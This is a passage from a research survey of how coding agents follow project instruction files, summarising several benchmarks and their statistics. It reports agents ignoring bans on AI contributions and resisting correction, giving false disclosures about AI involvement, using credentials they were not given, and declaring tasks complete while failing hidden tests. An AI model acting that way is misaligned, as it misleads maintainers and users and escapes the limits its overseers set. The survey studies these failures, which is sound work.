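Feedback from a second model didn't work as well. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the changes, 50.3% of the final versions passed the checks, fewer than with no feedback. TechTrenches was also disappointed by AI reviewers, but its account includes no measurements.

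Ma and colleagues developed Zoro, a middle ground between written rules and fixed checks. It attaches relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. Before starting the next step, the agent must point to the code that follows each rule and provide tests. Over 36 sessions, agents followed 80% of the rules with Zoro and 51% without it. The agent supplies its own evidence, so the developer still has to judge whether it is convincing.

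### Rules that a program can't fully check

Most of the rules in the invoice example can become checks, though some lose part of their meaning:

| Instruction | Possible check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run `make test-unit`, not `npm test` | Block `npm test` | Whether the agent runs any tests |
| Store money as whole cents | Require a special type for money | Amounts the agent doesn't recognise as money |
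| Put each endpoint in its own file | Count the endpoints in each file | Whether each file has a sensible name |
| Never edit a migration that is on main | Reject changes to those files | Very little |
| Ask before adding a dependency | Require approval when the list of dependencies changes | Whether the agent asked before doing the work |
| A correct total matters more than a fast response | Test orders with known totals | Trade-offs that the tests don't cover |

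Cai and colleagues started with 1,244 rules that developers had added or changed. They removed types of rule that leave no checkable trace in a project's files, then had three models pick out the rules that a short script could verify without mistakes. All three models agreed on 275, or 22% of the original 1,244. Teams should be able to automate more than that, because the strict criterion excluded rules such as "tests must pass", which a merge check can easily enforce.

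A more specific rule can help even when a check can verify only part of it. Cai and colleagues suggest replacing "please follow the architectural specifications" with an instruction to update `docs/api.md` whenever files under `src/api` change. A merge check can confirm that both changed, but someone still has to read the documentation to see whether it is right. Cai and colleagues also recommend leaving formatting to linters to make room in the instruction file for architecture and business rules.

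Some harnesses already include suitable controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines whether Claude Code's built-in controls, such as permissions and sandbox settings, could enforce the security rules in CLAUDE.md.

### One file for agents with different jobs

Sarajčić objects to shared instruction files because even a well-written instruction can be wrong for some of the agents that receive it. An instruction to stay read-only suits a reviewing agent but prevents a building agent from doing its job. Adding exceptions makes the file longer and leaves each agent to work out which paragraphs apply to it. In Kogen, each agent gets instructions, inputs and permissions for its own role.

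The objection is strongest for instructions about how an agent should work. Facts and conventions often apply to every role. In the invoice project, both the builder and the reviewer need to know that amounts are in whole cents, or the reviewer might miss a mistake. A team could keep such information in AGENTS.md and give each agent separate instructions for its role, for example through subagents.

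According to IT Brew, the podcast guest Ras Mic argues that these files waste tokens by adding text at every turn, except when they contain proprietary information that every conversation needs. Role-specific instructions don't meet that standard when several kinds of agent share a project.

Sarajčić would use tools outside the instruction file to enforce rules that apply to everyone. A merge check enforces them on finished code, whichever agent wrote it. Permissions can also enforce differences between roles. A reviewing agent without permission to edit files or run commands that change them stays read-only even if it ignores its instructions.

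## Which instructions show up in agents' commits

Commits stay in a project's history, so researchers can compare what an agent committed with the instructions it had at the time. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria and colleagues, November 2026) did this for 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They followed most instructions either every time or never, so hardly any had a rate near that average.

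### From 14,902 instructions to 2,053

The instruction files came from the collection behind *Agent READMEs*, and the commits came from AIDev, a dataset of code contributions by agents. Voria and colleagues treated each distinct text of a file as a separate version and matched every commit to the version in force when the agent made it. A small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, then picked out the candidate instructions in 621 versions. Most of them dropped out before anyone could measure compliance:

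| Stage | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| With a working check | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

An instruction is explicit if the file states it instead of leaving the agent to infer it from an example. It is actionable if it describes something concrete that an agent can do while changing code. It is observable if the changed files, the commit message or the branch name show whether the agent did it. In the invoice file, the rule about endpoints meets all three conditions, but the one about `make test-unit` is not observable.

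Voria checked the model's decisions on 84 of the 621 versions. The model was reliable on the first two conditions but too often judged the third to be met. In this sample, 27.7% of the genuine instructions were observable, while the model had judged 44.0% observable in the full set. At the sample's rate, the full set would contain about 4,000 observable instructions, not 6,552, so the researchers probably built checks for many instructions that can't be checked from a commit. The counts probably also include some instructions more than once, because a line that survives an edit appears in both versions of the file.

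### Writing the checks

Each instruction got its own checking script, which a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, wrote from a short description of what compliance would look like:

1. The model writes ten candidate scripts. Separately, it writes ten test pairs, each with one invented commit that follows the instruction and one that breaks it.
2. Every script runs on every pair. It passes a pair if it judges both commits correctly.
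3. The researchers' program accepts the best script if it passes at least two pairs and at least one other script agrees with it on 60% or more of the pairs it passes.
4. The accepted script runs on real commits that touch a file of the same type as those in its test pairs.

Two pairs out of ten is a lenient threshold. The researchers first required exact agreement between scripts, but in a pilot, almost no instruction had a script that met this requirement. Of the 2,429 instructions without a working check, 57% failed because no script passed two pairs, and nearly all the rest failed because no second script agreed with the best one.

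The last step, filtering by file type, matters because most scripts look for a violation and report compliance if they find none. Given a commit with no relevant files, 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported that the agent had followed the instruction. Without the filter, for example, a script that checks Python function names would report compliance for a commit that changed only a spreadsheet. The filter removes such cases, but it is crude. It counts a commit that touches any Python file as relevant to an instruction about Python tests.

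### Always or never

The 2,053 remaining instructions produced 18,594 pairs of an instruction and a commit. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Only 8.3% were in between. The median compliance rate was therefore 100%, although the mean was 59.8%. Ten imaginary instructions, each with three relevant commits, show how the two figures can be so far apart:

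```
Instructions 1-6:   3 of 3 commits comply    100%
Instruction 7:      1 of 3 commits complies   33%
Instructions 8-10:  0 of 3 commits comply      0%

Mean:   (6 × 100 + 33 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 63%
Median: midpoint of the 5th and 6th highest = 100%
```

A team can rely on the agent to follow six of the rules but should worry about three others. If the team saw only the mean, it might instead expect the agent to break each rule about four times in ten. Checking only two or three rules might not reveal the difference either, since the agent might follow all of them.

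Some of the split comes from instructions with few relevant commits. The median instruction had only three, and 540 of the 2,053 had exactly one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had followed every instruction at random 60% of the time, no more than about 9% of those instructions would have been at the extremes.

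So chance can't explain the split, but faulty scripts might explain part of it. A script that checks an instruction incorrectly tends to make the same error on every commit, which also produces a rate of 0% or 100%.

### Differences between categories and agents

The table shows the categories with at least 15 instructions that met a relevant commit. The others had nine or fewer.

| Category | Instructions | Mean compliance | Median |
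|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 15 | 85.3% | 100% |
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Quality | 37 | 63.5% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Management | 24 | 44.6% | 0% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
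| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Agents followed instructions on implementation details more often than instructions on testing. This was the only difference between categories that held up both in the full set and when the researchers required at least three or at least five relevant commits. The effect is small. If you drew one instruction of each type at random, the implementation instruction would be 15 percentage points more likely to have the higher rate than the lower one.

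Instructions on the development process, such as how to name branches, did significantly worse than three other categories in the full set. Only seven of these instructions had at least five relevant commits, too few to confirm the gap, though their mean of 21.4% was lower than the category's mean in the full set.

Copilot's commits complied with 66.0% of their instructions on average, Claude Code's with 52.2% and Codex's with 51.2%. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held under the stricter tests, but its lead over Codex didn't, probably because the number of Codex instructions fell from 117 to 22. Copilot may not be better at following instructions, because the three groups of files contain different instructions for different projects and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

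### How accurate the scripts are

One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented the instruction. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from about 62% to 80%. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If a file illustrates a naming rule with `invoice_total.py`, a faulty script might accept only that exact name. Agents would then seem to break the rule in nearly every commit, and the instruction would be counted in the "never" group. Since about 29% of the sampled scripts were faulty, the true share of instructions in that group could be considerably lower than 37.3%.

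Other faults make agents look better or worse than they are:

- Scripts that approve whatever they can't judge raise compliance when an irrelevant commit gets past the filter.
- Scripts read whole files before and after the change, not just the changed lines. An agent can get the blame for an old violation in a file it edited.
- Compliant text that was already in a file can hide what the agent failed to do.
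- A script may accept only one of several legitimate ways to follow an instruction, which lowers compliance.

Voria and colleagues describe their non-compliance figure as a lower bound. It would be one only if the lenient errors outweighed the strict ones, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere that they can't determine the net effect.

The commits also can't show what the agents would have done without the file. Some instructions match what a model does anyway, so an agent that never saw them would still seem to comply.

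The study doesn't give the dates of the commits or the versions of the agents. Its source, AIDev, comes from a 2025 paper, so the commits probably reflect the agents and models of that year. All of the harnesses have changed since, so the rates may not hold for the agents teams used when the study came out.

### Patches that pass the tests and break the rules

Controlled benchmarks avoid some of these problems, because researchers know which model ran and can record the whole session. *CORRECT CODE, BROKEN CONTRIBUTIONS?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, October 2026) introduced one called SWE-CC. It uses the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports from twelve Python projects. The original benchmark counts a patch as successful if the project's tests pass. In SWE-CC, the agent must also commit its changes and write a pull request description, and programs check the work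 against 823 of the projects' own rules.

The guidelines for Django, a web framework, require tests to compare true-or-false values with the function `assertIs`. In one example, an agent fixed a bug and passed every test but broke this rule by using `assertTrue`. Such rules differ between projects and sometimes contradict each other. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one.

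Most of the rules come from documentation for human contributors. Only three of the twelve projects had a file for coding agents that supplied any rules. Claude Opus 5 extracted the rules and wrote the checks. Two software engineers examined 150 checks and accepted an estimated 87.2%, a better result than for the scripts in the commit study. The checks also mostly cover the code an agent changed, not the whole file.

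Dang and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses. In half of the 8,000 runs, the agent received a link to the project's guidelines and an instruction to read them first. In the other half, it received a local file with all the extracted rules. These are the results in the OpenHands harness:

| Model | Tasks solved (link) | Rules followed (link) | Rules followed (file) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.4% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
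| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.6% | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.4% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.2% | 57.2% | 62.4% |

Compliance was slightly lower on average in the other harness, mini-SWE-agent. Solving more tasks wasn't associated with following more rules. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna solved more tasks than Kimi K2.5 but complied less when both had only the link.

Patches that passed the tests still broke an average of 7.7 rules when agents had the link and 6.6 when they had the file. In a typical run with the link, about 22 rules applied, and a program could check whether about 18 of them were followed. So a working patch typically broke about two fifths of the rules that a program could check. Dang and colleagues don't report how many working patches broke no rules, but presumably few did, given the high average.

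Eleven of the projects have policies on AI-assisted contributions, such as requiring contributors to disclose which tools they used. Agents with only the link followed these policies 15% to 21% of the time, depending on the harness. By calculation from the published category figures, these policies account for about 40% of all violations in those runs, and excluding them would raise compliance from 57% to about 67%. Some of the policies also require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't honestly do that, so it will fail the check even if it reads the rules carefully.

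The runs with a link also roughly show what agents do by default. Although agents were told to read the guidelines first, they tried to open them in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any of the text in 12.6%. Their 57% compliance therefore came mostly from runs in which the model never received the project's rules. With the local file, agents opened the rules in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by about nine points, but the number of tasks solved barely changed.

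This affects how to interpret the 59.8% that Voria and colleagues found. If agents can follow more than half of a project's rules without reading them, a good part of the compliance in real commits may have nothing to do with the instruction file. The two figures come from different rules and projects, though, so their closeness means little. The gain from reading the rules also varied greatly by type of rule. In mini-SWE-agent, compliance with commit conventions rose from 60% to 87%, while compliance with language and framework style rose only from 84% to 85%, because models already wrote in the usual style.

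An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. Dang and colleagues describe a one-line commit with no pull request text that followed all six rules that applied to it. A fuller submission with a description and release notes scored lower because it followed 23 of 24.

### Passing most checks and passing all of them

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) tests a wider range of instructions, with 217 tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). Each task has an average of 33 yes-or-no checks, which cover the system prompt, the user's request, instruction files, skills, saved notes and the correct use of tools. Three models judge the recorded session against these checks.

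Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 85.6% of the checks on average, but it passed every check in only 28.1% of the tasks. The other seven models passed about 80% to 84% of the checks on average, and passed every check in about 10% to 18% of the tasks.

A perfect result is hard to achieve on a long list. If each of 33 checks had an independent 85.6% chance of success, an agent would pass them all less than 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 passed them all far more often because its failures clustered in certain tasks and kinds of instruction. A team with one rule that must never be broken would learn little from either average and would need the result for that rule.

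The instruction files were not the main source of failures. In Kilo and Droid, which both read AGENTS.md, the models passed between 89% and 99% of the checks on that file. This is far above the rate in the commit study, but the difference doesn't show that agents had improved, because the task designers chose instructions with a clear yes-or-no answer and model judges replaced generated scripts.

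Ding and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to build their lists of checks. The model first did each task 16 times so that the checks could cover any instructions that appeared along the way. In a human review, more than 95% of the sampled checks were clear and based on evidence. The three judges also ranked the models in almost the same order, though they could still make the same mistakes. The benchmark doesn't report whether the code passed a project's tests, so unlike SWE-CC, it can't show how often a working patch breaks a rule.

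### What a commit leaves out

A commit contains the result of the work and very little of the process. An instruction such as "run the linter" is clear, but a tidy file doesn't prove that the agent ran it, since the model may have written tidy code without it. Instructions on building and running the project made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable instructions in the commit study, but only 2.9% of those that were also observable. The results therefore cover a small part of what projects ask agents to do before they commit.

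A study of commits can miss cases where an agent followed an instruction and cases where it broke one. If the agent on the invoice project asks a maintainer about a new dependency, as instructed, and the maintainer refuses, there may be no commit. If the agent edits an old migration against instructions, a developer might undo the change before it reaches the project's history.

A full session record fills many of these gaps. In SWE-CC, 50.3% of the violations in runs that passed the tests were visible only in that record. They include skipped steps, such as not running the test suite before committing, and broken disclosure rules, which Dang and colleagues count as rules about the process. Even with the record, the checks were conclusive for only 27% of the code-quality rules that applied, because most of the others required running further tools in the project's own environment.

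The effect of a goal is even harder to detect in commits. An agent that never considered speed might still choose a slower way of rounding that always gives the correct total. To find out whether the goal in the invoice file had any effect, a researcher would have to compare runs with and without it on tasks where the fast solution and the correct one differ.

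## Kinds of rules agents keep and break

Agents can comply with many rules they have never read, as the SWE-CC runs showed. In *Harness-IF* (July 2026), Huang, Que and colleagues tried to distinguish obeying a rule from doing the same thing out of habit. They scored 12 models one rule at a time and separately counted the rules that go against a model's habits.

### Rules that go against a model's habits

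Harness-IF has 60 coding tasks, such as fixing a backend bug or changing a data-processing script, each spanning several user messages. The researchers started from rules in public files such as CLAUDE.md and CONTRIBUTING.md, then filled gaps with rules that a model proposed and people reviewed. Each task has 25 to 35 rules, spread over the project's instruction file, the system prompt, the descriptions of tools and skills, and the user's messages. Every model did every task three times, which produced 37,616 verdicts of "kept" or "broken" on 256 different rules.

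To find out what models do unprompted, the researchers removed a rule and ran the task with nine models. When at least five of the nine went against the missing rule, it counted as an against-prior rule. The two scores then work like this:

```
z = 1 if the agent kept the rule, 0 if it broke it

accuracy               = sum of z / number of verdicts
against-prior accuracy = the same, over against-prior rules only

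Example with ten rules, five of them against-prior:
  other rules            1 1 1 1 1    5 of 5 kept
  against-prior rules    1 1 1 0 0    3 of 5 kept

accuracy = 8/10 = 80%    against-prior accuracy = 3/5 = 60%
```

Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model did worse on the against-prior rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. These are eight of the twelve:

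| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

The gap looks small partly because accuracy includes the against-prior rules, which made up about half of the verdicts. The averages imply that models kept about 72% of the against-prior rules and 84% of the rest, a 12-point difference.

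The 72% compliance rate is also fairly good evidence that written rules work, because most of the nine test models went against these rules when nobody stated them. The evidence would be stronger if all the labels came from those test runs, but only 44% of the against-prior verdicts concern rules labelled that way. For most of the others, the researchers relied on earlier judgements about what models tend to do.

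The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 took part in 87% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 judged 116 of the same cases, the two agreed on only 62%, which is not much better than chance. The direction of the gap is more certain, because all 12 models also did worse on against-prior rules when a program alone checked the rule, by an average of 13.1 points. But neighbouring models in the ranking are too close to separate, so a team can't use the table to predict whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 will follow its file better.

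### Missing actions and forbidden ones

The researchers also sorted the 8,440 failures by what the broken rule required. For example, an agent can break "run the linter" only by doing too little and "never create cache files" only by doing too much.

| What the rule demands | Verdicts | Failures | Share of failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action, or at least a certain amount | 27,306 | 6,507 | 77.1% | 23.8% |
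| No such action, or at most a certain amount | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| A preference | 1,867 | 175 | 2.1% | 9.4% |

Huang and colleagues report this under the heading "Failures Concentrate on Rules That Demand Action". Most of the failures do involve such rules, so a checker that looks only for forbidden behaviour would miss them. But agents aren't much worse at following these rules, since the two failure rates are only three points apart. The counts differ mainly because the benchmark has more than three times as many opportunities to omit a required action as to take a forbidden one.

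The subject of the rule made a bigger difference. Agents kept 82.6% of rules that set quantities and 81.6% of rules on using tools, but only 70.9% of rules on output, such as which language to reply in. Output rules were the hardest for 11 of the 12 models. In one case, the agent replied in the language of the surrounding files, although a rule required a different one. In another, two agents wrote an extra documentation file that a rule explicitly prohibited. The task seemed to invite an explanation, so to follow the rule the agents had to leave out something the models usually provide.

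Agents kept 79.1% of the rules in the project's instruction file, compared with 73.6% of those in the system prompt. The two contained different rules, so this doesn't show that the project file is the better place for a rule. A separate pilot in the same paper tested sources directly against each other.

### The odds of keeping every rule

Even the best score leaves a team with many broken rules. Suppose a file has 20 rules that apply to a task, and the agent keeps each one 86% of the time, about the rate for Claude Opus 4.7. If the outcomes were independent, the agent would keep all 20 only about one time in twenty. Two other patterns have the same average and give very different answers:

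```
Independent, 86% each:                 0.86^20        ≈  5%
16 always kept, 4 kept 30% each:       1^16 × 0.30^4  ≈  1%
All failures fall in the same runs:                     86%
```

The other two patterns illustrate both reasons to doubt that compliance with one rule is independent of compliance with another. Some rules are hard for nearly every model. On average, a model's results for individual rules correlated at 0.80 with those of the whole group. Models will almost never comply fully with a file that contains a few of these hard rules, but they often might with a file of 20 easy ones.

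Failures also occur together. An agent that doesn't create a required file breaks every rule about that file's contents, and Harness-IF counts this as one failure to avoid inflating the total. In the OctoBench study, too, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check far more often than it would have if failures were independent. The 5% therefore illustrates how quickly errors add up, and a team that wants the real figure has to count the runs in which its agent follows all of the team's rules.

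### Rules that require the agent to stop

Most of the rules in Harness-IF leave the agent free to finish its task, but some open-source projects have rules that forbid it from doing so. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular projects, quotes the policy of the code editor Zed: "we don't accept contributions from autonomous agents". The policy of DSPy, a framework for building programs on language models, includes an instruction for agents: "Instruct your user to submit the contribution themselves."

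Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents follow such policies. They read the policies of 102 open-source communities and built a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, from 106 real issues (reported bugs) in 49 repositories. Each issue tests one of four types of rule:

- **Refuse.** The project bans AI-generated contributions. The agent complies only if it declines and gives the ban as its reason.
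- **Disclose.** The agent must state truthfully that an AI helped, without naming the wrong company.
- **Verify.** The agent must run at least one of the checks the project requires, even if the check fails.
- **Hand off.** The project reserves a step for a person, such as opening the pull request, and the agent must leave that step to one.

Disclosure and verification rules add a step, but the agent can still complete the work. Refusal and handoff rules are restraint rules, which the agent can follow only by leaving something undone.

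Four agents worked on the issues under up to four conditions. In the unaided runs, the agents got the repository unchanged. In the reminded runs, the researchers added a sentence to AGENTS.md that contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. In the quoted runs, they put the rule itself in that file. In the corrected runs, an agent that had just broken the rule got one message that named the exact clause and asked it to fix the violation.

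| Rule | Runs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminded | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Corrected | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminded | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
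| | Corrected | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminded | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Corrected | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Corrected | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The corrected rows include runs that complied from the start. Yang and colleagues give no estimate for reminded or quoted handoffs.)

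Unaided agents rarely looked for the rules, opening the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding cases where the harness had already loaded the rule. The agent never opened the file in 242 of the 248 violations in these runs. The unaided figures for disclosure and verification therefore mostly reflect the agents' habits. Whatever the project's policy, GPT-5.5 usually runs tests and GPT-5.3-Codex usually doesn't.

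Quoting the rule raised disclosure for three of the four agents. It had no effect on verification, although according to the paper's summary, reminders and quotations improved both. Only a direct correction got the agents to run the checks, and it worked almost every time. This may be because the agent had nothing else left to do when the correction arrived, but had to follow the quoted rule while doing the whole task.

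Some disclosures were still false after corrections. In some runs, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro credited the work to Claude, and in others the agent ticked a box saying that no AI had taken part. Yang and colleagues point out that the harness could fill in the model's name itself, since it already has that information.

The zeros for refusal and handoff are less precise than they look. An agent that refuses some of the time can still produce a row of zeros by chance:

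```
An agent refuses with probability p in each run.
Chance of no refusal in n runs:  (1 − p)^n

The largest p that still gives a 2.5% chance of none:
  n = 30:  p = 1 − 0.025^(1/30)  ≈ 11.6%
  n = 9:   p = 1 − 0.025^(1/9)   ≈ 33.6%
```

The refusal results come from 30 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 11.6%. The handoff figures come from nine or ten runs per agent, so an agent with a true handoff rate of one third could have scored zero. The small samples also undermine the paper's claim that more capable models resist correction more. After being corrected, GPT-5.5 withdrew its contribution in none of 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

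### Why the agents didn't withdraw

Failing to read the policy explains the unaided runs but not the corrected ones, in which the agent was given the exact clause. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. This fits the corrected runs, where the agent had already written a fix. In the quoted runs, however, the four agents refused in only three of 116 runs, even though the ban was in AGENTS.md before they wrote anything and they had no work to undo.

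Another possibility is that agents put the user's request for a fix above the repository's ban, which came from people outside the conversation. Developers partly train models to make this choice, and an earlier version of Codex's built-in prompt gave direct user instructions precedence over AGENTS.md. An agent that works this way would follow a project's instruction to run tests, which doesn't interfere with the user's request, but ignore a ban that would leave the user without a fix.

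*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models simulated workplace tasks that could not be completed without breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it, and in 32.2% when the same rule appeared only in an internal document. In a sample of violations from runs in which the harness pressed the agent to finish, 83% of the agents' explanations gave the user's goal as a reason for overriding the rule. The stated reason may not be the real cause, but the difference in violation rates doesn't depend on what the agents wrote.

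These models stopped when the user set the limit, so they are capable of restraint. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether their four agents would also obey a ban if the user repeated it in the request.

The corrected runs are harder to explain this way, because a new message in the same session asked the agent to comply. The paper describes that message once as a request to fix the submission and once as a request to withdraw it. An agent asked to fix its submission could reasonably have improved the patch instead of withdrawing it.

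Whether the agents broke the bans is also debatable, because they ran in a closed copy of the repository and submitted nothing to the project. Yang and colleagues treat a commit with a pull request description as a stand-in for a submission, which is reasonable for an agent that works alone. But a developer may legitimately want a private fix for a bug in a project that doesn't accept AI-written code. The best response might be to write the fix and warn the developer not to submit it. The benchmark would count that as a failure, because the agent kept its contribution.

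### A rules file at a boundary

Security limits are a form of restraint, and breaking one even once can do real damage. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tests whether an instruction file keeps agents within such limits. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses the day before the main run in October 2026 and deposited the analysis code in a public archive at the same time, but the code was under embargo until November, after the run.

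The study used 20 small web applications with tests hidden from the agents. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 worked on all 20. Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each worked on 12 or 13. Each agent did its tasks with no instruction file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the harnesses' permission prompts to isolate the effect of the file, so the results don't show what a normal installation would allow.

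In a separate set of runs, three of the agents faced four kinds of limits on what they were allowed to do. For three of the four kinds, a filter outside the model blocked forbidden requests and logged each attempt.

| Condition | Filter in place | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No file | Yes | 3 of 45 runs had an attempt (7%) |
| Rules file | Yes | 2 of 45 runs had an attempt (4%) |
| Neutral file | No | 4 of 60 runs crossed a boundary (7%) |

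All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the filter stopped every one. Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions without the filter as well, but a mistake in the run script left those runs out. The study therefore can't show how often agents would have crossed a boundary with only the rules file to stop them.

The experiment also couldn't have detected a moderate effect on attempts. If a file halved the rate from 7% to about 3%, an experiment would need roughly 670 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it. One secondary result does suggest that a restraint rule changed behaviour. In all five runs without a file, OpenCode used a credential it hadn't been given. With the rules file, which prohibited this, it tried in one of five runs, and the filter blocked the attempt. Dhuri acknowledges that five runs on each side are too few to settle the question.

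The agents also showed restraint without any rule. When a service refused access, every run without a file ended with the agent reporting the problem to the user. Before a destructive step, agents asked a person for a decision in 11 of 15 runs without a file and 8 of 15 with the rules file. Agents can stop and ask when the situation itself looks risky. Fixing a reported bug doesn't look risky, so nothing in the task prompts them to stop, even in a project that bans AI contributions.

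### An action rule that one agent followed too far

The clearest effect of Dhuri's rules file was on hidden-test scores, not boundaries. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file, and 67.7% with the rules file. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Two lines in the file conflicted. One required any part of the application that might receive the same request twice, such as a payment request, to demand a unique key from the sender, so that repeating the request would have no further effect. The other was "Implement exactly what each task asks, nothing more." Codex CLI added the key requirement to parts of the applications that the tasks hadn't mentioned, and those parts then rejected requests without a key. The hidden tests never sent a key, so many of them failed.

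This happened in six of the 12 applications. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests passed because it had written them to include the key.

Codex CLI arguably followed the file more closely than the other agents did. A third line told agents to choose the strictest reading of an unclear requirement, and Codex CLI read the first line that way. Dhuri, who wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, didn't plan the clash and notes that the tests reflect only one defensible interpretation. Each agent did each task once, so the size of the drop could be different in a second run.

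In the invoice project, the rule "requests that create an invoice need a unique key" could cause the same trouble. An agent that applied it to an existing endpoint would break every shop that already sends orders without a key. Naming the endpoints the rule covers would remove most of the ambiguity.

### Reconciling the findings

Harness-IF and RepoComplianceBench seem to differ on which rules agents break most. Most failures in Harness-IF were missing actions, whereas agents in RepoComplianceBench often took the required actions but almost never refused or handed over. Part of the explanation is that the Harness-IF result is a count of failures, while the RepoComplianceBench result is a rate. The rates for required and forbidden actions in Harness-IF were nearly equal.

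The word "forbidden" also covers very different demands. An agent that must not create cache files can leave them out and deliver everything the user wanted. An agent that must not contribute at all can't. What matters is whether following the rule still allows the agent to finish:

| Rule | Can the agent still finish? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's checks | Yes | Kept in 4% to 92% of unaided runs, and 90% to 100% after a correction (Yang and colleagues) |
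| Don't do a certain thing along the way | Usually | Broken 21% of the time (Huang and colleagues) |
| Stop short, as the user asked | No | Broken 5% of the time (Lee and colleagues) |
| Stop short, as a document requires | No | Broken 32% of the time (Lee and colleagues) |
| Don't contribute to this project | No | Kept in 0% to 10% of runs with the ban in AGENTS.md (Yang and colleagues) |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so only large differences mean much. Those differences fit the idea behind against-prior accuracy. Running one more check is close to what a coding agent does anyway, while declining to fix an ordinary bug goes against nearly all of its training. Yang and colleagues suspect that training never rewards an agent for stopping, but they didn't test this.

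Longer sessions may widen the difference. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over long conversations, models keep adding what a rule requires but gradually return to doing what a rule prohibits. Each required element a model adds stays in the conversation as an example for its next reply, while following a prohibition leaves no such example.

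By this reasoning, an agent is most likely to break the invoice file's rule "Ask a maintainer before you add a dependency", because following it means interrupting a task the agent could finish on its own. The rule about migrations should be easier to keep, since the agent can usually write a new migration instead of editing an old one. Repeating the dependency rule in the request might help, if Lee and colleagues' result also holds for coding agents. For bans and human approvals, Yang and colleagues recommend controls outside the agent, such as a required review or a check that blocks the merge.

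## File length, wording and long sessions

Common advice on instruction files is to keep them short, put the most important rules first and word them forcefully. However, Anthropic's 2024 guidance for long prompts instead recommends putting instructions at the end. Experiments on coding agents have begun to test each part of the common advice.

### One rule in files of different lengths

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) kept one rule the same and varied the file around it. The rule required agents to begin every function they wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. In sessions without an instruction file, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions.

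McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a program checked 16,050 functions.

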